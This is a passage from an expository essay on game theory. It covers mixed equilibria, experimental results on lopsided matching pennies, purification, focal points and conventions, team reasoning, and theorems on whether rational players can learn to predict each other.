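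Modelling an opponent's goals did not always help. In the symmetric games, the selfish modelling player did worse than the selfish goal-only player against tit-for-tat and against other selfish or generous modelling players, largely because its model of them was wrong. Assuming a 50% chance of each act worked better than confidently attributing the wrong goal. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, the modelling player also could not tell how spiteful an opponent was, since any player with a negative λ nearly always defects there. This hardly matters for forecasting more Prisoner's Dilemmas, but it would matter in a game where mildly and extremely spiteful players choose differently.

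None of the players in these tournaments forecast by counting, so Qi and Vul did not directly compare behaviour forecasts with models of goals. A player that counted "top row" choices would probably have failed for the same reason as tit-for-tat. It could have counted something more useful, such as how often its opponent chose the act with the higher average payoff. That count would carry over to new payoffs, but someone who keeps it has already gone most of the way towards attributing a goal. (Machine-learned forecasts of human play, which can also carry over to new games, belong with the experiments on people.)

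A behaviour forecast can work very well while the situation stays the same, and it avoids mistakes about goals, but a predictor who has identified a player's goal can apply it to a new situation. Suppose Bob hunted stag on 18 of 20 mornings when a shared stag was worth 3 and his threshold was one half. Ann hunted stag on 12 of those mornings. Now the payoffs change to Skyrms's, which raise Bob's threshold to three quarters. His record alone still suggests that he will hunt stag. A predictor who thinks that Bob wants the highest payoff and expects Ann to go on as before attributes to him a belief of 0.6 that she will hunt stag. That is below his new threshold, so the prediction is hare. This predictor still needs a record, but of Ann's choices rather than Bob's. If Bob actually hunts stag out of habit, or because he likes the company, counting his own mornings would have given a better forecast.

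## When several options are equally good

A predictor might know everything Bob believes and how much he wants each outcome, and still be unable to predict which animal he will hunt. With Skyrms's payoffs, Bob prefers to hunt stag if he thinks Ann is more than 75% likely to hunt stag, and prefers to hunt hare if he thinks she is less likely than that. If he thinks the probability is exactly 75%, he is indifferent between the two.

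This exact tie would disappear if Bob's belief were 0.74 or 0.76. But in games such as matching pennies, each player is indifferent between their options at the only Nash equilibrium, so anyone who expects equilibrium play in those games must also expect ties.

The Stag Hunt has two equilibria, and games with several equilibria pose a problem that is easily confused with indifference. A hunter who is 90% sure which animal her partner will hunt has a clear best act, whichever animal it is. But a predictor cannot work out from the payoffs which animal she expects him to hunt. Indifference, by contrast, leaves the choice open even when the predictor knows the player's conjecture.

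### Matching pennies with one large prize

In 2001, Goeree and Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, tested a lopsided version of matching pennies. Ann chooses the row and Bob the column, and the payoffs are in cents:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In every cell, one of the two would have done better by switching, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Let *q* be the probability that Bob plays Left. Ann's expected payoffs are

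- Top: 320*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 40 + 280*q*
- Bottom: 40*q* + 80(1 − *q*) = 80 − 40*q*

These are equal when 320*q* = 40, so *q* = 1/8. Now let *p* be the probability that Ann plays Top. Bob's expected payoffs are

- Left: 40*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 40*p*
- Right: 80*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 40*p*

These are equal when *p* = 1/2. In equilibrium, then, Ann plays Top half the time and Bob plays Left one time in eight.

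We calculate each player's equilibrium probabilities from the other player's payoffs alone, so the probabilities depend on what the *other* player wants, as they did when Alice was deciding how often to run Bobble's AI. If we cut Ann's payoff of 320 to 80, which makes the game symmetric, Bob should play Left half the time instead of an eighth. Ann should still play Top half the time, even though the prize for it is only a quarter as large.

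This means that changing one player's payoffs can change the other player's behaviour instead. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Lecture G-04*, describe a soldier on night guard who may fall asleep and an officer who may inspect him. If the soldier stays awake, the officer gets 3 for leaving him alone and 2 for inspecting. If the soldier sleeps, the officer gets 0 for leaving him alone and 1 for catching him. If the soldier sleeps with probability *s*, the officer is indifferent when 3(1 − *s*) = 2(1 − *s*) + *s*, which gives *s* = 1/2. The soldier's punishment does not appear in this equation, so in equilibrium a harsher one leaves him asleep just as often, and the officer inspects less. Raising the officer's payoff for catching a sleeper from 1 to 9, however, cuts *s* to 1/10.

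### What people did in this game

Goeree and Holt recruited economics students at the University of Virginia, had them play each version once and paid them their winnings. Each version had 50 students, 25 choosing rows and 25 choosing columns. A third version cut the top-left prize to 44 cents.

| Ann's top-left prize | Top, in equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, in equilibrium | Left, observed |
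|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The equilibrium prediction for the row players was right only when the payoffs were symmetric, and Goeree and Holt attribute that match to coincidence. In the other versions, nearly all the row players chose the option that offered them the larger possible prize.

The column players look much closer to equilibrium, but they probably weren't indifferent. Against opponents who play Top 96% of the time, Right is worth about 78 cents and Left about 42. A column player who expected row players to be tempted by Top had a strong reason to play Right, and most column players did. The difference was smaller for the row players. With 16% of column players choosing Left, Top was worth 85 cents and Bottom 74. If one of the four students who chose Left had chosen Right instead, Bottom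 would have been slightly better.

Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Jack Ochs on a similar game, in which row players still chose Top considerably more than half the time after as many as 50 rounds, so lack of practice alone does not explain their behaviour. Risk aversion cannot explain it by itself either. Because Bob can only get 40 or 80, his attitude to risk does not change the probability of Top that leaves him indifferent, and Ann's equilibrium probability stays at one half. Ann's risk aversion does affect how Bob plays in equilibrium. If her utility were the square root of her payoff in cents, he would play Left 18% of the time.

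Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, fitted several games of this type well by combining risk aversion with noisy choice. In their model, players choose better acts more often but don't always choose the best, and they expect the same of each other. The estimated levels of risk aversion were similar across the games and close to those found in auctions and lottery choices, which makes it less likely that the model fitted well only because it was flexible.

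Choosing the option with the larger prize can also be a mistake. In another game in Osborne and Rubinstein's notes, two players each choose A or B. The second player pays the first 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability one third. Of 2,049 people in the first role, 65% chose A, while 82% of 1,780 people in the second role chose B. Against those opponents, A was worth an average of 0.36 and B 0.82, so most people in the first role chose the worse option.

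### Why would an indifferent player mix in the right proportions?

The experiments suggest that people often don't play the equilibrium probabilities, and in theory it is puzzling why they ever should. In the equilibrium of the lopsided game, Ann gets an average of 75 cents from Top, Bottom or any mixture of the two, so her desires give her no reason to play Top with a probability of exactly one half. But if she uses any other probability and Bob knows it, he is no longer indifferent between his options, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

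#### Randomising on purpose

Ann might toss a coin. People sometimes randomise deliberately, and Osborne and Rubinstein cite bluffing in poker, tax audits and shop discounts. But they doubt that equilibrium theory captures why people randomise. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know how often it audits, and is far from indifferent between auditing a lot and auditing a little. A child playing matching pennies is usually trying to guess what the other child will do, or to mislead them.

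Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw mixing as a form of concealment. Suppose Ann's opponent in ordinary matching pennies might find out her probabilities, though not how her coin will land. If she shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who knows this will always show tails, and she will lose 0.2 per round on average. If she shows heads half the time, he gains nothing by finding out. Any chance of being found out therefore breaks the tie in favour of 50%. Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, generalise this idea by letting each player privately estimate the probability that the opponent will find out her mixed strategy. They show that, for nearly all two-person games, players with such estimates can come as close as we like to a mixed equilibrium while almost all of them strictly prefer what they do.

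In the lopsided game, Ann would even want Bob to know her probabilities. If he knows that she plays Top 49% of the time, Left is slightly better for him, so he plays it and she averages 177 cents. If he knows that she plays Top 51% of the time, he plays Right and she averages only 60 cents. That gives her a strong reason to keep her probability of playing Top just below one half. But this reason holds only if Bob can learn her probabilities and believe that she will stick to them, which he could not do in a single anonymous round in a laboratory.

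#### Mixtures as other people's conjectures

Ann might not randomise. On a reading that became popular from the 1970s onward, she plays either Top or Bottom, and "Top with probability 1/2" describes what Bob believes about her. Dekel and Siniscalchi take this view, and allow players to randomise only when the game explicitly supplies a device for doing so. This reading partly explains why Ann's probability depends on Bob's payoffs. The probability is Bob's belief, and one half is the belief at which he is indifferent, so Ann does not have to choose it to make him indifferent.

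Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players would need to know for their conjectures to form an equilibrium. They count a player as knowing something if she gives it probability 1. Their Theorem A is about two players:

*Suppose that both players know the payoffs, know that they are both rational, and know each other's conjectures. Then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.*

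The proof takes only a few lines.

1. Take any act to which Bob's conjecture gives a positive probability, such as Top.
2. Bob is certain that Ann is rational, and certain about her payoffs and her conjecture. If Top were not a best response to that conjecture, he would be certain that she won't play it. So Top is a best response.
3. By the same argument, every act to which Ann's conjecture gives a positive probability is a best response to Bob's conjecture.
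4. If we now read each conjecture as a mixed strategy, each strategy uses only best responses to the other, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the theorem's conditions all held and Bob thought Ann was 96% likely to play Top. Bob's best response would be Right. Ann would know this, so she would be certain that he would play Right, and she would play Bottom to earn 80 cents instead of 40. Bob would know that too, so he could not think she was 96% likely to play Top.

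The theorem establishes an equilibrium in the players' conjectures, not in their acts. If Bob's conjecture is 1/2 and Ann's is 1/8, every act is a best response, so all four cells of the matrix are possible. Ann may play Top and Bob may play Left, for example, although Bob then gets 40 and would have got 80 from Right. Osborne and Rubinstein complain that an equilibrium read in this way predicts very little, because it implies only that each player will choose some best response to the equilibrium beliefs. Strictly speaking, even 24 row players out of 25 choosing Top would be consistent with it. A column player who still put the chance of Top at 50% after seeing that result would be forecasting badly, but the theorem does not require conjectures to match frequencies.

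In a simpler result, Aumann and Brandenburger show that if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will *do*, then the players' acts are in equilibrium. In matching pennies these conditions can never all hold, because the game has no equilibrium without mixing.

Aumann and Brandenburger use the example of a woman buying a car to show how Ann could know Bob's conjecture, which may seem far-fetched. The woman knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her. They add that they don't want to make too much of this story. With three or more players, the requirements are stricter, since two people may have different conjectures about a third. The players must then also start from the same prior probabilities, and their conjectures must be common knowledge, with the same endless levels as common belief. Dekel and Siniscalchi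 consider assumptions like these too strong to justify equilibrium. They conclude that equilibrium "cannot arise out of strategic reasoning alone", and that theories of learning may do better.

#### Small private preferences

In 1973 Harsanyi offered another answer, which economists call *purification*. A payoff matrix leaves out many small things that matter to the players. Ann may like the look of the top row, or slightly dislike doing the obvious thing. If she knows about these preferences and Bob doesn't, she can have a definite favourite even though her choice looks random to him.

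In the lopsided game, suppose playing Top is worth *r* extra cents to Ann and playing Left is worth *s* extra cents to Bob. Each player knows only their own number and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10.

1. Ann plays Top when 40 + 280*q* + *r* > 80 − 40*q*, that is, when *r* is above the cutoff *r*\* = 40 − 320*q*.
2. Bob plays Left when *s* is above his own cutoff, *s*\* = 80*p* − 40.
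3. Since all values from −10 to 10 are equally likely, *p* = (10 − *r*\*)/20 and *q* = (10 − *s*\*)/20.
4. Putting this *p* into Bob's cutoff gives *s*\* = −4*r*\*, and therefore *q* = 1/2 + *r*\*/5.
5. Putting this *q* into Ann's cutoff gives *r*\* = −120 − 64*r*\*, so *r*\* = −120/65, or about −1.85.

Ann therefore plays Top unless she dislikes it by more than 1.85 cents. From Bob's point of view, the probability of Top is 59%. His own cutoff is about 7.4 cents, so he plays Left 13% of the time. If the extras range only from −1 to 1 cent, the figures become 51% and 12.5%, very close to the equilibrium of the original game. Harsanyi proved that the equilibria of nearly all finite games can be approached in this way as the private differences shrink. Nobody has to mix, and nobody has to care whether anyone else is indifferent. (Foster and Young's use of perturbed payoffs, and a reflective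 oracle's way of breaking ties, belong with the theorems on learning.)

The private differences must be independent. If the same mood affected both players, each could learn something about the other from her own feelings, and the result might not hold. In some games played over several stages, small private preferences also do not lead back to the mixed equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein raise a more general worry about a related theory, in which players act on private signals unrelated to their payoffs. If a manager's pricing decisions depend on what he had for breakfast, a rise in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium. Harsanyi's players do act on things they care about, but someone who uses his theory to explain real behaviour still ought to say what those things are.

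Purification also fails to explain what Goeree and Holt's row players did, at least in this simple form. Larger private differences make Ann play Top more often, but with evenly spread preferences she never plays it more than 87.5% of the time. She reaches that maximum when the extras range up to 80 cents either way, and Bob then plays Left 31% of the time, about twice as often as the students did.

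Harsanyi's answer appeals to a predictor because it implies that Ann is not really indifferent. The 59% reflects Bob's ignorance of her desires, and a predictor who knew *r* and Ann's conjecture could predict exactly what she will do. In practice, nobody can measure a person's desires to the nearest cent, so the predictor would have much the same probability as Bob.

### Picking a can of soup

A person can be truly indifferent between options, as when a shopper who wants a can of soup faces a row of identical cans and has no hidden preference for any of them. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing*, in which a person takes an option because she has more reason to take it, from *picking*, in which her reasons are evenly balanced but she takes one anyway. The traditional examples of picking are Al-Ghazali's hungry man with two identical dates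 and Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally good piles of hay.

Picking is common in everyday life, even if, as Leibniz thought, no two things are ever exactly alike. Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, explains her and Morgenbesser's argument that although the cans may well differ, the shopper doesn't know how or doesn't care. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit suggested that standard decision theory works mainly for medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very large ones need separate treatment.

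People who often have to pick may make a *second-order decision*, which is a decision about how to decide. A shopper might resolve always to take the left-hand can, which saves her from dithering and is perhaps less effort than tossing a coin. An observer who watched her for a month could predict her choices very accurately, but he would be wrong to conclude that she preferred left-hand cans, because she adopted the habit out of indifference. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser thought this refuted revealed preference.

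The mistake would matter as soon as conditions changed. If the shop charged a cent more for the left-hand can, an indifferent shopper who noticed would take another one, while somebody who preferred left-hand cans might pay the extra cent. Until then, a count of the shopper's past choices is the best forecast available. A belief–desire model cannot improve on it, because her beliefs about soup and her desires for it are the same whichever can she takes.

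A fixed habit for choosing between equally good cans of soup is harmless because no opponent can exploit it. In matching pennies, an opponent who noticed such a habit would win every round. But two people trying to coordinate do better if each can predict how the other breaks ties.

### When the players need to match

Suppose Ann and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons. They get a dollar each if they press the same one and nothing otherwise:

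| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *pure coordination game*. Ann and Bob have identical interests, and Ann needs to know only which button Bob will press. If she thinks he is even slightly more likely to press Left, she should press Left.

But Ann can't work out what to expect by reasoning about Bob's expectations. Bob will press Left if he expects her to press Left, he will expect that if he thinks she expects him to press Left, and so on. Every step is conditional, so adding more steps never establishes what either player expects. The same reasoning supports Right equally well. Aumann and Brandenburger mention this regress, in which each player does her part "because" the other does his, and say that its connection with common knowledge, if it has one, is murky. Common knowledge of the payoffs doesn't help here, because the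 payoffs are symmetric between the two buttons. If Ann and Bob reasoned identically from the payoffs alone, neither could favour a button, and they would match only half the time.

#### Labels

People match each other's choices much more often than they would by picking at random. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, with an imaginary prize if a partner they could not talk to named the same one. Of 42 people, 36 said heads, so two people drawn at random from that group would match about three times in four. He also asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a time or place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

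Schelling called such solutions *focal points*. A solution is focal because each person expects the other to notice it, and expects the other to expect the same. It need not be anybody's favourite. The payoff matrix doesn't include these expectations. Swapping the words "heads" and "tails" would leave every payoff unchanged, but it would probably swap the players' choices.

A predictor therefore needs to know how the players describe their options to themselves. Schelling's respondents were from New Haven, Connecticut, and people who usually arrive in New York by train may think of the station more readily than people who arrive by air. If Ann thinks of two buttons as red and blue while Bob thinks of them as left and right, a predictor who has noticed only the colours will mispredict Bob's choice.

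#### Precedent

The philosopher David Lewis, who later wrote against the Desire as Belief thesis, built a theory of social rules on Schelling's idea. In *Convention* (1969) he described how the telephone company in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, each would find the line busy, and if both waited, the call would not resume. The residents settled on a rule that the original caller rings back. It worked because everybody expected everybody else to follow it, and a rule that the other person rings back would have worked equally well.

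For Lewis, a *convention* is a regularity of this kind in a coordination problem that keeps coming up. Nearly everyone conforms, expects others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. The last time the line went dead, the caller rang back. That makes the same solution stand out this time, and gives people the starting expectation that reasoning from the payoffs could not give them. Pettigrew compares driving on the left in Britain to the shopper's habit with the soup. It is a tie-breaker for a whole society, and often nobody made the decision to adopt it. (Conventions between trained agents belong with the discussion of such agents as players.)

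Past success does not always settle what to do next, because people can extend a precedent in more than one way. Suppose Ann and Bob both pressed the left button yesterday, and it was red. Today the red button is on the right. "Do the same again" could mean pressing the left button or pressing the red one, and they will press the same button only if they noticed the same feature. Neither a record of their acts nor a complete list of their payoffs is enough to predict which button each will press.

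#### Hi-Lo and team reasoning

*Hi-Lo* is a coordination game that seems too easy to need labels or precedents. Each player gets a large prize (say, 180 cents) if both choose Hi, a small prize (say, 90 cents) if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. Both players choosing Lo is a Nash equilibrium, as is both choosing Hi, though almost everybody thinks Hi is obviously the right choice. If Ann thinks Bob will choose Hi with probability *p*, her best response is Hi when 180*p* > 90(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one third. If she is sure that he will choose Lo, she should choose Lo too, and her expectation is rational if he expects the same of her.

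If the players have kinder desires, and each wants the largest total for both, the payoffs become 360 and 180, but the game still has the same two equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma for dollars, by contrast, wanting the largest total made cooperation the best act whatever the other player did.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people in Hi-Lo use *team reasoning*. Ann asks "What should *we* do?" rather than "What should I do, given what he will do?" She ranks the four combinations of acts, sees that the best is for both to choose Hi, and does her part. She does not start from a conjecture about Bob, so the regress never begins. On this account, two players with the same utilities may act differently because one thinks as an individual and the other as a member of a team, so a predictor would also need to know which way each player reasons.

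Team reasoning still depends partly on expectations. If Bob is not following the best plan, it is of little use for Ann to do her part. Sugden thought that team reasoning gives a person a reason to act only if she has grounds for confidence that the others will reason the same way. In Bacharach's account, a team reasoner allows for the chance that some people will not reason this way, and chooses the plan that works best on average. On either account, a predictor has to know what Ann thinks about how Bob reasons.

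There is also a more ordinary explanation of why people choose Hi, which doesn't require them to reason as a team. If Ann has no idea what Bob will do and treats his two acts as equally likely, her expected payoff is 90 cents from Hi and 45 cents from Lo.

Goeree and Holt tested a game very close to Hi-Lo, with the same prizes of 180 and 90. The column player also had a safe option that paid 40 cents whatever the row player did. In one version, the row player got nothing if the column player took the safe option. Here, 96% of row players and 84% of column players chose Hi, and 80% of pairs won the larger prize. In another version, the row player got 400 cents if she chose Lo and the column player took the safe option. This change should not have mattered. A rational column player never takes the safe option, because tossing a coin between Hi and Lo earns more on average whatever the row player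 does. But only 64% of row players and 76% of column players now chose Hi, and 32% of pairs won the larger prize.

Row players who chose Lo in that version were making a mistake, on average. At most 24% of column players took the safe option, so Lo was worth an average of at most 96 cents, compared with 137 for Hi. But the result is not clear evidence against team reasoning, because Lo and the safe option together pay the pair 440 cents, compared with 360 when both choose Hi. A team that cared only about its total would aim for the 440, even though the column player would get only 40 of it.

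Another of their experiments is harder to explain by team reasoning. Two players each choose an effort from 110 to 170. Each earns the smaller of the two efforts, minus *c* times her own effort. Any effort is an equilibrium if both choose it, and both earn the most at 170. When *c* was 0.1, most of the 50 students chose efforts at or near 170. When *c* was 0.9, most chose efforts at or near 110, although a pair would still have earned more at 170 (17 each, compared with 11).

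Ordinary expected utility explains the difference fairly well. Raising your effort by one unit always costs *c* and gains 1 only if the other player's effort is at least as high as your new level, so it is worth doing when the probability of that is above *c*. Someone who thinks her partner is 50% likely to choose the higher effort should choose it too when *c* is 0.1, but not when *c* is 0.9. The list of equilibria is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict this difference. A team reasoner of Bacharach's kind who doubted her partner might also choose a low effort, but her doubt would then explain most of that choice.

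### When a habit becomes known

Labels and precedents affect what Ann does by affecting what she expects of Bob. A predictor who knew her conjecture about Bob would not need them, and could work out her best response from the conjecture and her payoffs. But if Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to press either button, and she breaks ties by always pressing the left one, the predictor also has to know about that habit.

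If Bob knows that Ann presses Left when she is indifferent, he will press the left button to match her. If Ann realises this, she is no longer indifferent but has a good reason to press Left, and a belief–desire model will predict that she does. In matching pennies, the same kind of knowledge gives Ann a reason to break her habit. If Bob knows that she always plays Top when she is indifferent, he will play Right, and once Ann expects this, she should play Bottom.

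## Can rational players learn to predict each other?

Bob can use Ann's tie-breaking habit only once he knows about it. If they play repeatedly, he could count her past acts, but the counts will mislead him if she is also adjusting to what he does. He could instead assign probabilities to the strategies Ann might be following, including ones that respond to his play, and update them by Bayes' rule as he sees what she does. Ann could do the same with Bob, and each would then be trying to learn the strategy of someone who is also learning.

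In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players like this can learn to predict each other if they meet one condition. Much of the later work is about whether rational players can ever meet it.

### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's players repeat the same game forever. Each knows her own payoffs and sees everybody's acts, but need not know what the others want. A strategy here gives a probability for each act after every possible history of play. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies, updates it after every round, and plays a best response that takes later rounds into account.

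If every player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, rational players' forecasts of each other become accurate with probability 1. A prior contains a grain of truth when it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use. Under this condition, the players' behaviour also comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy.

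A simple case shows why a small grain of truth is enough. Suppose Bob's strategy involves no randomising, and Ann gives it a prior probability of 1/1000. Each time Bob does something she thought 50% likely, the probability she gives his strategy doubles, and no round can lower it. A probability of 1/1000 can double at most nine times without passing 1, so she can be this unsure at most nine times, however long the game goes on.

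Kalai and Lehrer illustrated the condition with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) also discusses. Each player believes that the other follows some *grim trigger* strategy. A grim trigger strategy cooperates until a fixed day, or forever, but defects permanently once anybody defects. The dollar prizes are the same as earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 1 when only one defects). If Ann is nearly sure that Bob will defect from day 10, and she cares enough about the future, she does best to cooperate through day 8 and defect from day 9. This is also a grim trigger strategy, so Bob's prior contains a grain of truth about her as long as it gives every such strategy some probability.

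The theorem guarantees good forecasts only of what actually happens. Suppose Ann cooperates forever because she believes that Bob would respond to a single defection by defecting forever. She never tests that belief, so it may be false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that this does little harm in a repeated game where players know their own payoffs and see every act, because some approximate Nash equilibrium would produce nearly the same play. But Ann's belief is still not a reliable guide to how Bob would react to a defection, even after a thousand rounds of accurate forecasts.

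### Why such priors are hard to find

From 1997 John Nachbar argued that rational players will rarely have priors of the right kind. Foster and Young's *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (2001) illustrates the difficulty with a version of matching pennies. Ann and Bob care only about the current round, and each believes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. After any number of rounds, Ann's estimate will almost never be exactly the one that makes her indifferent, so she shows one face for certain. Which face she shows changes as evidence comes in, and the same is true of Bob. Their priors allow for any fixed probability of heads but not for one that changes, so each prior leaves out what the other player really does.

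Bob could add Ann's real strategy to his prior, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that this would change his forecasts and so might change his best response. Ann would then have to add his new strategy to her prior, which might change her best response, and so on. The players need a set of strategies that includes the best responses of people whose beliefs range over that set. The grim trigger strategies are such a set, but a very small one.

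Nachbar proved that in games such as matching pennies no collection can meet four demands at once, which Wyeth and colleagues list roughly as follows:

- Each player learns to predict the other's acts.
- If the collection contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- For every strategy that randomises, the collection contains a deterministic one that only ever does things the randomising strategy had a reasonable chance of doing.
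- Each player always has a nearly best response within the collection.

These demands conflict. Suppose Ann, who wants the faces to match, has a nearly best response that never randomises. The collection also contains the strategy that, after every history, shows the opposite face to hers. If Bob used that strategy, Ann would lose every round. But she would also learn to predict him, so she could do much better by matching the face she expects. Her strategy would therefore be far from a best response, which contradicts the assumption.

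### Matching pennies with unknown prizes

Nachbar's result is about Bayesian players whose beliefs range over certain kinds of strategy. Foster and Young wanted a result that would hold for any prior and any method of learning from observed acts. In their opening example, two people play matching pennies once a day, and the loser buys the winner a prize that depends on the faces. Call them Ann, who wins if the faces match, and Bob, who wins if they differ:

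| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann shows heads** | Bob buys Ann an ice cream cone | Ann buys Bob a coke |
| **Ann shows tails** | Ann buys Bob a bag of chips | Bob buys Ann a milk shake |

Both players like all the prizes and also like money. Their tastes never change, and neither knows the other's. Suppose for now that they care only about the current day's round, and that the first ten days go like this:

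| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | H | T | T | H | H | H | T | H | T | H |
| **Bob** | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H |

Bob has been alternating, so Ann might predict tails for day 11 and show tails herself. But if Bob is also a good predictor, he will foresee this and show heads, and her prediction will be wrong. Whenever their predictions lead both players to show a particular face for certain, one of them will have predicted wrongly. For both to predict well, at least one of them must randomise, and the other must know roughly what the probabilities are.

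Suppose Bob is about to randomise, and the record has led him to think that Ann will show heads with probability 0.127. A rational player randomises only if he is exactly indifferent, so his utilities must satisfy

0.127 · *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 · *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 · *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 · *u*(buy shake).

The left side is the expected utility of showing heads and the right side that of showing tails. Rearranging the equation gives

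[*u*(drink coke) − *u*(buy cone)] / [*u*(eat chips) − *u*(buy shake)] = 0.873 / 0.127 ≈ 6.874.

Bob's preference for getting a coke over paying for a cone must therefore be about 6.874 times as strong as his preference for getting chips over paying for a shake. He shows tails for certain if the true ratio is 6.9, and heads for certain if it is 6.8.

Foster and Young assume that chance drew Bob's utilities from a continuous range before the first day. Ten days of play have 4¹⁰ possible histories, about a million, and each leads Bob to one prediction about Ann. His own utilities do not affect that prediction, because chance drew them independently of Ann's and she cannot see them. So at most about a million exact ratios could make him indifferent on day 11. Even for an endless game, all such ratios could be listed in advance, and a number drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of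 being on such a list. The same argument applies to Ann, so with probability 1 neither player is ever indifferent, and on every day at least one of them predicts badly.

#### The theorem

Jordan, whose three-player coin game Hart and Mas-Colell used, had already given this kind of argument for short-sighted players. Foster and Young extended it to players who care about the future. Their theorem has these conditions:

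- Two players forever repeat a finite zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives positive probability to all of both players' acts.
- Before the first round, chance adds a small random amount to every payoff, drawn independently from a continuous range. Everyone knows how chance makes the draws, but each player learns only her own payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational. They may be patient or impatient, provided that they discount the future at least slightly.
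- Each player may use any rule for predicting the other, as long as the rule relies only on acts that both can observe.

A player "learns to predict" if the average squared gap between her forecasts and the other player's real probabilities shrinks to zero, even if she still makes occasional bad forecasts. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict and play never comes close to Nash equilibrium. The theorem means that at least one player's bad forecasts never become rare.

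In the abstract of an earlier draft, Foster and Young wrote that somebody makes a serious error "in almost every time period". They changed this to "a positive fraction of the time" in the published abstract. The published wording is the safer description of the theorem, which has the same conditions in both versions. The stronger wording fits the short-sighted players in the example.

Patient players are harder to deal with because they might follow elaborate patterns that involve no randomising and so are predictable. The proof excludes this in four steps:

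1. A player who tosses a fair coin every round can expect roughly zero on average, whatever the other does. Since the two payoffs add up to roughly zero, neither player can expect much more than zero if both are forecasting well.
2. Suppose Ann were almost certain to show heads in the next round, and Bob forecast this. He could show tails, win the round and toss coins from then on, and so expect clearly more than zero. Therefore Ann must be randomising, and so must Bob.
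3. The same reasoning applies to the round after that, so both must randomise for as many rounds in a row as we like.
4. A player who randomises for that long must be indifferent between showing only heads and showing only tails throughout the stretch. As in the example, this happens only for exceptional payoffs, which have probability zero.

Foster and Young add a corollary that covers any finite game with any number of players. If the random amounts come from a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, there is a positive probability that some player never learns to predict. This result is much weaker, because the probability may be tiny. In a Stag Hunt, for example, the argument works only if the random amounts are large enough to turn the game into something like matching pennies.

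The theorem also depends on perfect rationality. When Bob's ratio is 6.875, he must always show tails, even though he would lose almost nothing by tossing a coin. The proof does not apply to players who sometimes randomise between options that are almost equally good.

#### What unknown desires contribute

The problem would disappear if the prize were always one dollar and both players valued dollars equally and knew it. Both would then know that the equilibrium is 50/50, and each could predict the other's probabilities correctly. With unknown prizes, Ann's equilibrium probability depends on Bob's tastes, as in Goeree and Holt's lopsided game, and his depends on hers. Ann does not know Bob's tastes, so she cannot work out the exact probability that would make him indifferent.

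A player could try to infer her opponent's desires from his acts. Foster and Young consider the best case, in which each player correctly works out how likely every possible set of tastes is, given everything that has happened. Jordan had shown that such forecasts do approach equilibrium. But a forecast of 60% heads can be exactly right on average across the possible opponents who fit the record and still be badly wrong about each of them, if 60% would show heads for certain and the other 40% would show tails for certain.

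Harsanyi's players, in the previous section, also had small private preferences, yet their opponents forecast their play correctly. The difference is that Harsanyi's players can have new preferences each time they play, whereas Foster and Young's keep the same ones. In the earlier example, Ann plays Top unless she dislikes it by more than 1.85 cents, which gives a 59% chance of Top. If her feelings about Top change at random every day, 59% remains the best forecast. If she always dislikes Top by 3 cents, she will play Bottom every day for as long as she expects Bob to play his equilibrium strategy. Bob will notice and start playing Left, which will make Top attractive to her, and neither will have a settled strategy for the other to learn.

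These results concern predictors who are also players. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find regularities in the players' average behaviour, as happens when the frequencies in fictitious play approach one half. An observer also has the advantage that nobody reacts to forecasts she keeps to herself. The theorem applies only to players who learn from each other's acts, so it does not cover a player who can inspect the other's program.

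### Reflective oracles

If Ann and Bob are programs that can read each other's code, they don't need to learn from past acts. But if each simply ran the other, they would face an infinite regress. Oesterheld's program avoids this regress by sometimes cooperating without running the other player. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids it by giving both players a device to consult.

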